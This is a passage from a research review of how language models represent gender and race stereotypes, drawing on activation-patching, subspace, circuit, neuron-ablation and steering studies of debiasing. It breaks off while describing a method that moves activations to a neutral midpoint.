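Shan and Mueller removed parts of a model and looked for changes. Other researchers have instead copied a gender or race signal into a text that lacked one. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, by Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, did this for both gender and race in the same model, OLMo-7B-Instruct.

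### From prostate cancer to nurses

The researchers had the model write short descriptions of invented patients. Women made up 94% of its patients with multiple sclerosis and 98% of its patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The figures in US studies are about 76% and 64%.

To find where the model represents a patient's gender, they used activation patching. They ran the model on "The patient is Male" and saved the activations for the word "Male" from each layer's MLP, the part of a layer that contains its neurons. Then they copied these activations into the prompt for a patient description, one layer and one token at a time, and calculated a rewrite score:

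rewrite score = (*p* after − *p* before) / (1 − *p* before)

Here *p* is the probability of "Male". A patch that raised *p* from 10% to 55% would score 0.5, and one that made "Male" certain would score 1. Across six diseases for which the model wrote about too many women, the score was highest at layer 18, a middle layer, on the last token of the disease's name. Copying the activation at its normal strength did not change the patients' gender, but doubling it made every patient with multiple sclerosis or sarcoidosis male, and the descriptions remained fluent.

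Next, Ahsan and colleagues took the activation from "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer that didn't mention that the patient was male. When they scaled it up, this activation also made every patient male. An unscaled activation from preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8% to 96%.

They also tried the "prostate" activation on occupations, using the prompts that Vig and colleagues had written for GPT-2. They filled the templates with 28 stereotypically female professions and kept the 46 sentences that the model continued with a female pronoun. They used 20 of these to choose a scaling factor of five and tested it on the other 26. The pronoun changed in 25 of them, and a factor of seven changed the last one. In a sentence about a nurse who "was fired because she repeatedly failed to follow", "she" became "he" and the rest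 of the phrase stayed the same.

This transfer is strong evidence for a shared gender signal because the two contexts have so little in common. The prostate cancer prompt contains no occupation or pronoun, and a model is unlikely to have learned a special link between prostates and the pronouns of secretaries. If the later layers handled each occupation's gender separately, an activation from a prompt about a disease should not work for nurses, secretaries and teachers alike. Ahsan and colleagues also chose the layer using diseases, so they did not pick it to suit these occupations.

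But the test shows only that a shared signal *can* set the pronoun, not that "nurse" normally leads to "she" through that signal. The patch adds the shared term from the first section's equation at five times its normal strength, which could overwhelm any remainder, *r*(*o*), specific to the occupation.

Ahsan and colleagues also don't report a control patch from a disease unrelated to gender. If "he" is the model's default, any strong disturbance to the word "nurse" might produce it. The preeclampsia result makes this less likely, but it comes from patient descriptions. Copying the "preeclampsia" activation into sentences about engineers and sheriffs would test more directly whether the model switches to "she".

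### A subspace for pronouns

Trinley and colleagues used a different method to search for stereotypes in models from several families. They used sentences in which three mechanisms would lead to different pronouns. For example, a text introduces a technician as "they", then mentions a customer who is "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. The model would choose "they" if it kept track of the pronoun the text gave the technician, which is called binding, "she" if it repeated the most recent pronoun, and "he" if it followed the stereotype.

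For each mechanism, they looked for a **subspace**, a set of directions in the model's activations that carries the relevant information. Their method, distributed alignment search, works as follows:

1. Run the model on two texts, a base and a source, and take an activation from the same layer in each.
2. Rotate both activations, which expresses the same information along new axes.
3. Replace some of the base's coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and let the model continue.
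4. Check whether the model now gives the pronoun that the mechanism predicts from the source, and adjust the rotation so that this happens more often.

Trinley and colleagues used a version that also learns how many coordinates to swap, and they trained one rotation for all 60 occupations together. For the stereotype mechanism, a swap succeeds if the model gives the pronoun it would prefer for the source's occupation without any context. The table shows how often the swaps succeeded, first in the search for the best layer and then after full training on text pairs designed to isolate the stereotype.

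| Model | Layer search | Full training | Pronouns the model prefers without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 58% | A mix of "he", "she" and "they" |
| OLMo-2-1B | 60% | 38% | "He" for every occupation |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67% | 69% | "She" for 55 of 60 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 76% | 89% | Mostly "he", some "they" |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 60% | "He" for 49 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 95% | "He" for nearly every occupation |

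The last column matters because a swap that always produced "he" would match nearly all of Qwen's preferences without containing any information about occupations, so Qwen's 95% is weak evidence. The 89% for OLMo-2-13B is more convincing because its preferences vary more. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-2-9B, the subspace for recency did better than the one for stereotypes on the pairs designed to isolate stereotypes.

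Even perfect accuracy would not show that the swapped coordinates contain a general "male" or "female" signal. They might contain the identity of the occupation, which later layers could use to look up a separate pronoun for each job. Trinley and colleagues tested the rotations on a fifth of the text pairs, apparently without holding out whole occupations.

The stereotype and binding subspaces behaved similarly when each rotation was tested on the pairs designed for the other mechanisms, but the recency subspace behaved differently. In OLMo-2-13B, the binding rotation scored 80% on the stereotype pairs and the stereotype rotation scored 82%. Both scored 54% on the recency pairs, where the recency rotation scored 73%. The binding and stereotype rotations were less alike in Gemma-2-9B, where they scored 44% and 70% on the stereotype pairs.

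The model therefore seems to represent "this technician is 'they'" in much the same place as "technicians are usually 'he'". The model can't have learned the first as an association with technicians in training, because the text can assign any pronoun to any occupation. If stereotypes use the same coordinates, at least the last stage of processing them is probably shared by all occupations, which fits the "prostate" result. Earlier layers could still store a separate association for each occupation.

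The OLMo-2 models retrieve a stated pronoun with a few attention heads, which Trinley and colleagues think the models also use when they apply a stereotype. Removing random heads from those models had little or no effect, but in Llama-3.1-8B, removing the chosen heads had no more effect than removing random ones. Trinley and colleagues inferred the link to stereotypes from the overlap between subspaces and did not test it on sentences where only a stereotype could supply the pronoun.

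They also predicted the models' pronoun probabilities with a formula that combines the three mechanisms. The formula has one stereotype weight for each pronoun and none for individual occupations. Its predictions had a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995 to the models' real probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match, but removing the stereotype term lowered the similarity by at most 0.056. Because the formula fits nearly as well without that term, the close fit can't show whether the models store stereotypes as a general signal or occupation by occupation.

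### Changing a patient's race

For race, Ahsan and colleagues used two diseases that OLMo-7B-Instruct links with particular groups. The model made 69% of its sarcoidosis patients Black and 74% of its hepatitis B patients Asian, compared with about 38% and 21% in US studies. For each disease, the researchers tried to change the patients to three other groups, each of which had originally made up at most 13% of the patients.

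Patches now had an effect at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20. Ahsan and colleagues patched layers 4 and 19 alone, at up to five times normal strength, and then together with up to five neighbouring layers on each side. For each approach, the table gives the highest share of generated patients who were in the target group.

| Disease and target group | Layer 4 alone | Layer 4 with neighbours | Layer 19 alone | Layer 19 with neighbours |
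|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B, Black | 88% | 73% | 49% | 45% |
| Hepatitis B, White | 50% | 61% | 54% | 33% |
| Hepatitis B, Hispanic | 99% | 97% | 12% | 98% |
| Sarcoidosis, Asian | 88% | 71% | 92% | 84% |
| Sarcoidosis, White | 50% | 54% | 61% | 70% |
| Sarcoidosis, Hispanic | 96% | 98% | 17% | 91% |

Patching a single layer worked less reliably for race than for gender. Doubling one activation changed every patient's gender. For race, patching neighbouring layers together improved the average result, so Ahsan and colleagues concluded that information about race is more dispersed.

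Most of the improvement around layer 19 comes from the Hispanic target, which patching that layer alone hardly affected. Patching neighbouring layers as well didn't help with the Black or Asian targets, and patching layer 4 alone was enough to make 88–99% of patients Black, Asian or Hispanic. White patients were the only ones that were hard to produce with every kind of patch. Ahsan and colleagues also scaled up the single-layer patches but not the grouped ones, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

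They also found that a race activation in OLMo-7B-Instruct can work across many texts, although less reliably than a gender activation. They took 1,000 hospital notes about patients with anxiety and copied in an activation from "The patient is Black" or "The patient is White". When asked for the patient's race, the model gave the copied one in 79% of answers for "Black" and 76% for "White", compared with about 95% for gender. The model also judged patients to be at risk of depression about eight percentage points more often with the "Black" activation than with the "White" one.

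### Spread across layers is not the same as specific to occupations

None of these race tests involved occupations, so they can't show whether models store racial stereotypes separately for each occupation. If layers 14 to 24 each contributed a little to a general "Hispanic" signal, a researcher would have to patch many of those layers at once to change a patient's race, even if the model used that same signal for every disease and occupation.

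The race equivalent of the "prostate" test would be to copy an activation from "hepatitis B" into prompts about occupations. If this made "Asian" more likely for janitors, sheriffs and engineers, it would be evidence of a general race signal, even if the researcher had to patch many layers.

Researchers don't agree that gender is always more concentrated than other categories. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) found that both gender and demographic bias were concentrated in a few layers of GPT-2 and Llama 2. The components responsible changed when the models were trained further, even on tasks unrelated to bias.

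Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, compared gender with nationality, which is related to race but not the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, they identified the 500 neurons that contributed most to each of seven kinds of bias. On average, the gender set shared 35% of its neurons with another set, and the nationality set shared 38%. Most bias neurons were in the last two layers. By contrast, *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) located most gender neurons in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in a text-rewriting task. Where researchers find a signal evidently depends on the task and the search method as well as the model.

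A study of race in admissions and hiring comes closer to testing how widely a race signal applies. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave Gemma 2B university applicants whose names suggested a race, and used distributed alignment search to find a subspace of the model's activations that represents race. They then replaced the contents of that subspace with the average across races while the model made hiring decisions for 40 job roles. This reduced their bias score from 7.3 to 2.7, on a scale from 0 to 50 that measures how much decisions vary with race among equally qualified applicants.

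Intervening on the same subspace failed when Nguyen and Tan presented the admissions task as a bulleted list. The model had admitted about 41% of applicants, but after the intervention it admitted only 1–5% of each group. Here the race signal depended more on the prompt's layout than on whether the applicant wanted a university place or a job. The signal could vary with context in this way without varying between occupations. But the hiring result is weaker than it looks, because removing a random subspace also lowered the score, to 4.0, and Nguyen and Tan don't break the results down by role.

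### A feature for Black identity

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, studied race with sparse autoencoders from Gemma Scope, which Shan and Mueller also used. They ran hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mention race, through instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and looked for features that predicted whether a patient was Black or White.

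In each model, the most predictive feature was active on terms such as "African American". In the larger model, it was more active on a Black patient's summary than on a White patient's about 72% of the time, against 50% by chance. It also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, and to stigmatising concepts such as cocaine use and incarceration.

To test whether the feature affects the models' answers, Ahsan and Wallace increased its activity and asked the models whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing the activity of a feature for White identity changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The models' written explanations never mentioned race.

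This feature looks more like a general marker than a set of separate stereotypes, because a single direction responds to an identity and several stigmatising concepts, and also influences a judgement about violence. It doesn't show how the model links race to occupations, but it weakens the claim that race has no general signals.

Removing the feature had a large effect in simple tasks, but removing even more features had little effect in realistic ones. When the smaller model wrote about invented patients with cocaine abuse, the share who were Black fell from 88% to 46%. When the larger model wrote about patients with uterine fibroids, the share fell from 99% to 73%. Ahsan and Wallace then had the models assess real patient notes and medical scenarios that stated the patient's race. Removing all seven or nine features related to race changed the models' preference for "Yes" or "No" by at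 most 2.9%, and removing them in five layers at once worked no better.

They suggest that race may be localised in simple tasks but more dispersed and entangled with medical concepts in realistic ones. Alternatively, the autoencoders may have missed part of the race signal, or other parts of the model may have compensated for its removal. In either case, the failed ablation would make race look more scattered than it is.

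### Four labels against two

Studies of race often use four groups, while studies of gender use two. This difference alone could make race look more complicated. According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), earlier research found that language models represent the contrast between male and female as a single direction, and a category with several members as a simplex, a shape with one corner for each member. A simplex with two corners is a line, one with three is a triangle, and one with four is a tetrahedron, which needs three dimensions. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that the representations of three related languages form a triangle and those of four form a tetrahedron.

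If racial groups work the same way, removing one direction will leave two others in place. The remaining skew might look like evidence of a separate stereotype for each occupation, even if the model used the same three-dimensional signal for all of them.

A fairer comparison would use two racial groups. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), researchers took the average difference between a model's activations for White and Black names and used it to turn approvals into denials. Differences between two sets of names from the same racial group were smaller and much less effective at this. So when only two groups are compared, race can also have a direction that changes the model's decisions.

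The number of labels also affects patching, because a patch that weakens "Asian" can strengthen any of several other labels. This might explain part of the difference Ahsan and colleagues found between race and gender, but it doesn't obviously explain why patching layer 4 alone could produce Hispanic patients while patching layer 19 alone could not.

### Black and white as colours

"Black" and "white" can also refer to colours. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared base Llama 3 models with aligned versions, which had been trained further to be helpful and safe. In word-association prompts, the models had to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative words about half the time.

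| Llama 3 70B | Share of negative words paired with "black" |
|---|---|
| Base model | 64.1% |
| Aligned model | 91.4% |
| Aligned model, prompt mentions colour | 93.6% |
| Aligned model, names such as DeShawn and Jake instead | 38.5% |

When Sun and colleagues asked the model directly whether it agreed with such associations, alignment had the opposite effect, reducing agreement from 49.6% to 8.1%. They think the aligned model suppresses bias when it detects that a question is about race, but often treats "black" and "white" in a word list as colours.

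To test this, they copied activations for the two words from the smaller Llama 3 8B into a question about whether a masked word referred to race or colour. Activations from the aligned model's word lists favoured "color" almost exactly as much as activations from prompts about colour did. Activations for names favoured "race". The base model slightly favoured "race" in every case.

Sun and colleagues then replaced the activations for "black" and "white" in the aligned 8B model with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white". Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the replacement worked best in early layers. Training the model to treat the words as racial terms reduced biased pairings to 42.4%. In this case, strengthening a race signal reduced the bias.

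Unlike "Black" and "White", "male" and "female" don't have a common second meaning, so a comparison may show a weaker race signal simply because the model has not interpreted the prompt as being about race. This matters more for tests that use only "Black" and "White" than for Shan and Mueller's experiment, where "Asian" and "Hispanic" appear next to them and make the meaning clear.

### Pronouns and other cues

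English pronouns also mark gender but not race. *Translate With Care* (2025) contrasts English, which has "he" and "she", with Finnish and Turkish, which use one pronoun for everyone. An English text that refers back to a nurse will often reveal the nurse's gender but need not reveal the nurse's race. A model trained to predict the next word therefore often has to choose between "he" and "she" for people in all kinds of jobs. It could plausibly develop one efficient gender signal and learn about race from more varied clues, such as names, places and dialect.

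*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) derived a gender direction from third-person sentences with explicit gender markers, but a race direction from first-person texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. A difference between directions derived this way could come from the cues rather than from how the model organises gender and race. Gender is also easier to detect from some cues than from others. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that, in Llama-3.2-3B, a classifier could identify the gender of a name at the end of a message with at most 72% accuracy, but could tell writing styles associated with women from those associated with men with 99% accuracy.

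Pronouns are unlikely to explain why models have gender stereotypes at all. *EuroGEST* (2025) tested 24 multilingual models in 30 languages, which express gender in different ways, and found 13 of 16 gender stereotypes consistently across them. But the models might have learned these stereotypes from English and applied them to other languages, and a model can have a stereotype without one concentrated signal behind it. Researchers could test the pronoun explanation by training one model only on Finnish or Turkish and another on comparable English text, then repeating the patching experiments for gender. If the gender signal were as scattered in the first model as the race signal is in OLMo, but concentrated in the second, English pronouns would be a likely cause of the difference.

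## Can a stereotype be removed while recognition of the group stays intact?

A developer who weakens a model's link between "nurse" and "she" usually wants to keep the link between "sister" and "she". Shan and Mueller are optimistic that this is possible. Summarizing their ablations, they call stereotyping and recognition "mechanistically independent". But Veloso and Schütze found the two "severely entangled" and concluded that ablation is an unreliable way to remove gender bias.

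The two papers directly contradict each other only on gender, which is all that Veloso and Schütze studied. Shan and Mueller themselves describe race bias as deeply entangled with recognition.

### Factual and stereotypical prompts

Veloso and Schütze's dataset, GKnow, uses five kinds of gendered words. Each prompt gives the model a word of one kind and tests whether it predicts a word of another, which makes 20 combinations. The table shows the eight they analysed most closely.

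| The prompt contains | The model predicts a pronoun | The model predicts a gender |
|---|---|---|
| A pronoun | – | "She identifies as" → "female" |
| A word for a gender | "The woman is nice, isn't" → "she" | – |
| A first name | "Mary is nice, isn't" → "she" | "Mary identifies as" → "female" |
| A gendered noun | "The sister is nice, isn't" → "she" | "The sister identifies as" → "female" |
| A stereotyped word | "The nurse is nice, isn't" → "she" | "The nurse identifies as" → "female" |

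A prompt counts as stereotypical if the word it gives or the word the model has to predict is a stereotyped one, and as factual otherwise. The stereotyped words are 40 occupations and 62 adjectives, such as "nurturing" and "assertive", so the results cover more than jobs. Veloso and Schütze used 6,992 of the full dataset's 91,490 prompts.

### Finding a circuit

A **circuit** is a part of a model that can do a particular task more or less on its own. It consists of attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them, which researchers call edges. Veloso and Schütze looked for the smallest circuit for each kind of prompt in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B:

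1. Pair each prompt with an altered version in which the gender is reversed.
2. Estimate how much each edge contributes to the difference between the model's answers to the two.
3. Keep the edges with the largest contributions, ablate all the others, and add more edges until the circuit recovers at least 80% of the model's performance.

The estimate in the second step resembles the attribution scores that Shan and Mueller used for features:

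edge score = (*u*′ − *u*) × average gradient at *v*

Here *u* is the output of the component that sends information along the edge, and *u*′ is its output on the altered prompt. Veloso and Schütze averaged the gradient at the input of the receiving component, *v*, over five steps between the two prompts. Even a circuit of 100,000 edges contains less than 7% of the edges in these models.

They then tested each circuit on the other tasks. The table shows how much of Llama's performance each circuit recovered when the model had to predict a gender.

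| Circuit found on | Pronouns | Names | Gendered nouns | Stereotyped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 91% | 82% | 48% | 42% |
| Names | 82% | 88% | 55% | 49% |
| Gendered nouns | 98% | 92% | 81% | 71% |
| Stereotyped words | 100% | 93% | 83% | 80% |

The circuit for stereotyped words fully recovered the model's performance on pronouns, a factual task, and did slightly better on each factual task than the circuit found for that task. But the circuits for pronouns and names recovered less than half of the performance on stereotyped words. In Llama, the parts that stereotyping uses therefore seem to be nearly enough for recognition, but stereotyping needs additional parts.

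The circuits for stereotyped words and pronouns share only 8% of their combined edges, but this could be consistent with full recovery if one circuit is much larger than the other. For example, if a circuit of 10,000 edges lay entirely inside one of 100,000, the two would share only 10% of their combined edges. A difference in size could also explain the uneven recovery.

The method may also exaggerate the entanglement. For stereotyped words, the altered prompt uses an explicitly gendered word instead, so "nurse" might become "male". An edge that only carries the meaning of "male" differs between the two prompts and can get a high score, even if the model doesn't use it to link nurses with women. Prompts with gendered nouns are altered in the same way, which could be one reason the circuits for gendered nouns and stereotyped words share 42% of their combined edges. Replacing "nurse" with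 an occupation that has no strong stereotype would avoid this problem.

How much of the performance a circuit recovers also depends on the form of the answer. When the model had to predict a gender from stereotyped words, a circuit found on the same kind of words but with "she" or "he" as the answer recovered only 37% of the performance. A circuit found on gendered nouns, with a gender as the answer, recovered 71%. When the model had to predict a pronoun instead, the circuit found on the same kind of words and the circuit found with the same form of answer did about equally well, at 78% and 75%. Some of what these circuits share probably serves to produce a particular kind of answer.

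### Removing the neurons behind the stereotypes

Veloso and Schütze also tested whether ablating neurons could remove stereotypes. They used integrated gradients to find the neurons that contributed most when the model predicted a gender from a stereotyped word. Then they set the top 10 or 50 to zero, or to their average activity, and tested the model on new prompts of both kinds. The table gives the average probability of the expected answer, as a percentage.

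| Ablation | Stereotypical prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 67.7 | 91.5 |
| 10 neurons set to zero | 63.6 | 90.1 |
| 50 neurons set to zero | 47.0 | 79.9 |
| 50 neurons set to their average | 61.5 | 88.2 |
| OLMo-7B, none | 63.7 | 90.1 |
| 10 neurons set to zero | 56.3 | 85.5 |
| 50 neurons set to zero | 56.3 | 82.8 |
| 50 neurons set to their average | 49.8 | 57.5 |

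In Llama, stereotyping fell more than recognition did. Zeroing 10 neurons lowered the probability of the expected answer by 4.1 points on stereotypical prompts and 1.4 points on factual ones, and zeroing 50 lowered it by 20.6 and 11.6 points. Stereotyping and recognition are therefore partly entangled in this model, and a developer might accept the smaller loss in recognition.

The results for OLMo are less encouraging. Going from 10 neurons to 50 didn't reduce stereotyping any further but did more damage to recognition. Setting the 50 neurons to their average activity lowered the probability on factual prompts by 32.5 points, more than twice the fall on stereotypical ones. Veloso and Schütze point out that both settings can put a model into a state that never occurred in training, so neither cleanly measures what the neurons normally do.

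The Llama result also depends on the measure. The percentages are shares among three answers: the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word such as "they" or "person". When Veloso and Schütze zeroed 50 neurons, the neutral share on stereotypical prompts rose from 3.4% to 29.2%, and the shares of both genders fell. The ratio of the expected gender to the opposite one fell from about 2.3 to about 2.0 on these prompts, and from 12.8 to 6.5 on factual prompts. These ratios are rough because they come from averages, but they suggest that the ablation weakened the model's preference for the expected gender over the opposite one more for "sister" than for "nurse". For "nurse", it mainly made a neutral answer more likely, which may be what a developer wants.

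Zeroing neurons that appeared only in the stereotypical set had almost no effect. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed 50 of them in Llama, the probability of the stereotyped answer went from 67.7% to 68.0%, and no preferred answer changed. Most neurons that matter for stereotypes therefore also contribute to recognition. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the highest-scoring neurons tend to be shared, so a list without them has to include weaker ones.

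Results on a second dataset, DiFair, are similar. It contains sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, some with clues to a person's gender and some without. Zeroing 50 neurons in Llama reduced the gap between masculine and feminine answers by about two-thirds in both kinds of sentence. A developer who tested only the sentences without clues would think the ablation had succeeded, because they would not see that it also weakened the model's use of gender clues.

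Some of these neurons may affect grammar more than gender. Veloso and Schütze looked at the ten most likely next words for stereotypical pronoun prompts in OLMo. After they ablated the top five neurons, the number of personal pronouns among these words fell from 308 to 130, while verbs rose from 232 to 344. The ablation could therefore reduce stereotyped pronouns simply by making all pronouns less likely.

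### Damage beyond gender

Chandna and colleagues looked for side effects on tasks unrelated to bias. In GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 2, they used prompts such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" to find the edges that contributed most to gendered continuations. They replaced the information on these edges with information from a prompt that had a nonsense word or a neutral occupation instead of "doctor". Then they measured how well the models could judge whether sentences were grammatical and find the names of people, places and organisations in a text.

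In Llama 2, this reduced gender bias by 28.8%, but performance fell by 5.7% on grammar and 6.3% on names. In GPT-2 Large, with a second prompt, about a doctor who did a miracle, bias fell by only 1.2% while performance on grammar fell by 10%. Bias about nationalities was sometimes easier to remove. With one form of prompt, it fell by 35.4% in Llama 2, and performance on both tasks barely changed.

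These tests show that edges involved in bias are often used for other tasks too, but the tests don't measure whether the models could still recognize a person's gender. The main results also lack a comparison with randomly chosen edges, so some of the damage may come from disturbing any 3,000 edges in Llama 2.

The edges that matter for a bias can also change when a model is trained further. Chandna and colleagues found that the edges for nationality bias changed even after training on Shakespeare, though they report that the bias stayed the same. A developer who had disabled particular edges might therefore have to find new ones after each update. The result also weakens the case that a model stores a stereotype in any one set of edges.

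### Editing out one kind of gender and keeping the other

A developer can try to separate two kinds of information within the same layer instead of removing whole neurons or edges. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) did this by permanently changing the weights of MLPs in the upper middle layers of three Llama models.

They gave the models sentences such as "The salesperson laughed because", using 219 professions that people associate with one gender but that aren't gendered by definition. They also used the same sentences with 13 pairs of words that are gendered by definition, such as "king" and "queen". This let them estimate which dimensions of a layer's output vary with stereotypes and which vary with factual gender. The edit erases the dimensions linked to stereotypes, except those linked much more strongly to factual gender.

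In Llama 2 13B, factual gender was concentrated in a few strongly linked dimensions, while stereotypes were spread over many weakly linked ones. Erasing 712 dimensions and keeping 12 in the first edited layer removed 99.6% of that layer's measured association with stereotypes, but also 69.4% of its association with factual gender. Across the 12 edited layers, the edits removed 54% to 69% of the association with factual gender.

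To test the edited models, they fitted an equation to the models' pronouns for words they had not used in the edit:

*p*("he") − *p*("she") = *a* × stereotype rating + *b* × factual rating + constant

People had rated each word on both scales, from −1 for female to 1 for male. A successful edit would bring *a* close to zero and leave *b* unchanged. The table lists *a* first, then *b*.

| Model | Original | All stereotype dimensions erased | Factual dimensions kept |
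|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 / 0.311 | 0.118 / 0.171 | 0.128 / 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 / 0.322 | 0.098 / 0.159 | 0.119 / 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 / 0.333 | 0.084 / 0.157 | 0.140 / 0.209 |

Keeping the factual dimensions preserved more recognition of gender, but not all of it. In Llama 2 13B, this selective edit reduced the effect of stereotypes by 51% and that of factual gender by 36%. Erasing everything reduced them by 60% and 51%, a worse trade-off. In Llama 3 8B, the selective edit removed less of both than full erasure did. The loss of factual gender per unit of stereotype removed was about the same, so by this measure the selective edit looks like a weaker version of full erasure.

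Results were more favourable on WinoBias, where Llama 3 8B was originally 36.8 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit stereotypes than on sentences that defy them. The full edit reduced this gap to 18.8 points and the selective edit reduced it to 18.7, so protecting factual gender did not make the edit less effective on this test.

Limisiewicz and colleagues also edited a translation model, which needs factual gender to translate correctly into Czech because the language marks the gender of many nouns. After an edit that didn't protect factual gender, the gap between the model's scores for translating men's and women's occupations into Czech grew from 2.1 points to 17.7. With strong protection, the gap was 7.2 points, but that edit also removed slightly less of the stereotype.

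### Why the studies disagree

The most important difference is how much stereotyping each ablation removed. In Shan and Mueller's main gender result, only about three of the 328 occupation labels seem to have changed. An ablation that changes stereotypes so little would probably do little damage to recognition, even if the two shared every neuron. Zeroing 50 neurons in Llama, by contrast, lowered the share of stereotypical prompts on which the model preferred the expected answer from 78.8% to 52.5%. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to adjust them until they removed the same amount of stereotyping, then measure how much each one reduced recognition.

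Shan and Mueller's race result is better evidence that a stereotype can be separated from recognition of the group, because the racial skew fell by about a third while accuracy on names fell by two percentage points. Nobody has tested race with prompts like those in GKnow. Such a test could include explicit statements of a person's race.

Names may also be the wrong test for gender. In Llama, the circuit for names recovered 49% of the performance on stereotyped words, and the circuit for gendered nouns recovered 71%. An ablation could therefore leave recognition of names mostly intact but damage recognition of words like "sister" or "queen". Shan and Mueller didn't test those words. But names are not always separate from stereotypes. *Observable Propagation* (2023) reports that a language model given a traditionally gendered name uses the same features to predict a pronoun and a likely occupation.

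The studies also measure recognition differently. Shan and Mueller counted correct labels, which can hide a loss of certainty, while Veloso and Schütze measured probabilities. Counting answers would make Veloso and Schütze's smaller ablation look almost harmless, because Llama still preferred the expected answer on 98.9% of the factual prompts, down from 100%. The damage from their larger ablation would still show, because it lowered the figure to 89.6%.

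Sparse autoencoder features could be more selective than neurons. If one neuron responds to both "nurse" and "sister", zeroing it affects both words, but an autoencoder might split its activity into two features that a researcher can remove separately. Shan and Mueller's results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because they didn't ablate neurons for comparison. The two studies also used different models, and the large differences between Llama and OLMo suggest that the choice of model matters a good deal.

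Shan and Mueller's reversed prompts, in which the model wrote the label before the word, give less support to the idea that stereotyping and recognition are independent. Removing attribution or correlation features reduced the gender skew for occupations but also lowered accuracy on names. Because that ablation came after the label, this is only weak evidence that the clean separation depends on the prompt format.

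Together, the studies make it unlikely that models' gender stereotypes are fully independent of their recognition of gender. Partial separation remains possible, and the clearest evidence is from Llama 2 13B, where a selective edit preserved more factual gender information for the amount of stereotyping it removed.

### Overlap without a general marker

Even complete entanglement would not show that one marker serves every occupation. Suppose a model had three neurons, each of which handled one occupation and one gendered noun:

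| Neuron | Stereotype | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| A | "nurse" → "she" | "sister" → "she" |
| B | "librarian" → "she" | "aunt" → "she" |
| C | "secretary" → "she" | "queen" → "she" |

Zeroing all three neurons would remove every stereotype and all recognition of the group, so a study that averaged over the words would find stereotyping and recognition completely entangled. Yet the stereotypes in this model are occupation-specific, since zeroing neuron A would change the answer for "nurse" but not for "librarian" or "secretary".

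Veloso and Schütze's results can't rule out an arrangement like this, because they searched for circuits and neurons using many stereotyped words at once and didn't report results for each word. They found individual neurons that contribute to several tasks. One, in OLMo's last layer, pushes "she", "her" and "woman" in one direction and "spokesman" in the other, and it was important for predicting pronouns from names, gendered nouns and stereotyped words. It could be part of a general marker. But the model has to use the parts that output "she" however it arrives at that answer, so sharing this late in the computation is weak evidence of how the model stores the association. The same caution applies to the overlap that Trinley and colleagues found between stereotypes and pronouns stated in the text.

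The prompts in GKnow could be used to find a circuit on some occupations and test it on others. Limisiewicz and colleagues came closer to this by testing their edits on professions they had not used to make them. The effect of stereotypes on those professions fell by about half, which would be hard to explain if the model stored a separate link for each job. But they measured only the average effect across all the held-out professions, some of which may closely resemble ones used in the edit.

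## Does one correction work across jobs in realistic tasks?

If a model uses a general marker, a developer should be able to find it with one set of prompts and then correct how the model treats people in jobs not included in those prompts. Most of the experiments so far used short, artificial texts. Tests with real résumés are closer to how companies use language models, and they show whether a correction still works when the task changes.

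However, hiring tests measure a different kind of bias. In Shan and Mueller's word lists, the model infers a group from an occupation, as when it labels a nurse "Female". In a hiring test, the model sees a name that suggests a group and makes a decision about the applicant. A model could favour women for every job and still write about carpenters as men. So if one correction worked for hiring in every field, it would show that a marker of the applicant's group influences many decisions, but not that the word "nurse" activates that marker.

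### Moving activations to a neutral midpoint

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used 111 real résumés from people in information technology. They gave each résumé names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and had models decide whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

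In simple prompts, the average gaps in interview rates in the four open models were below two percentage points. When the researchers added details about the employer, such as Meta's description of its culture, the gaps grew to as much as 12 points. Wherever a clear bias appeared, the models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. A preference for women is the reverse of the usual stereotype about IT, so the test probably did not measure the occupational associations that Shan and Mueller studied.

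To correct the bias, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' activations:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, that differ in the person's race or gender. Average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *u*.
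3. Find the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups' average positions along *u*.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation to that midpoint.

With *r*₁ and *r*₂ as the two averages and *v* as an activation, the last two steps are:

*b* = ½ (*r*₁ · *u* + *r*₂ · *u*)

new *v* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

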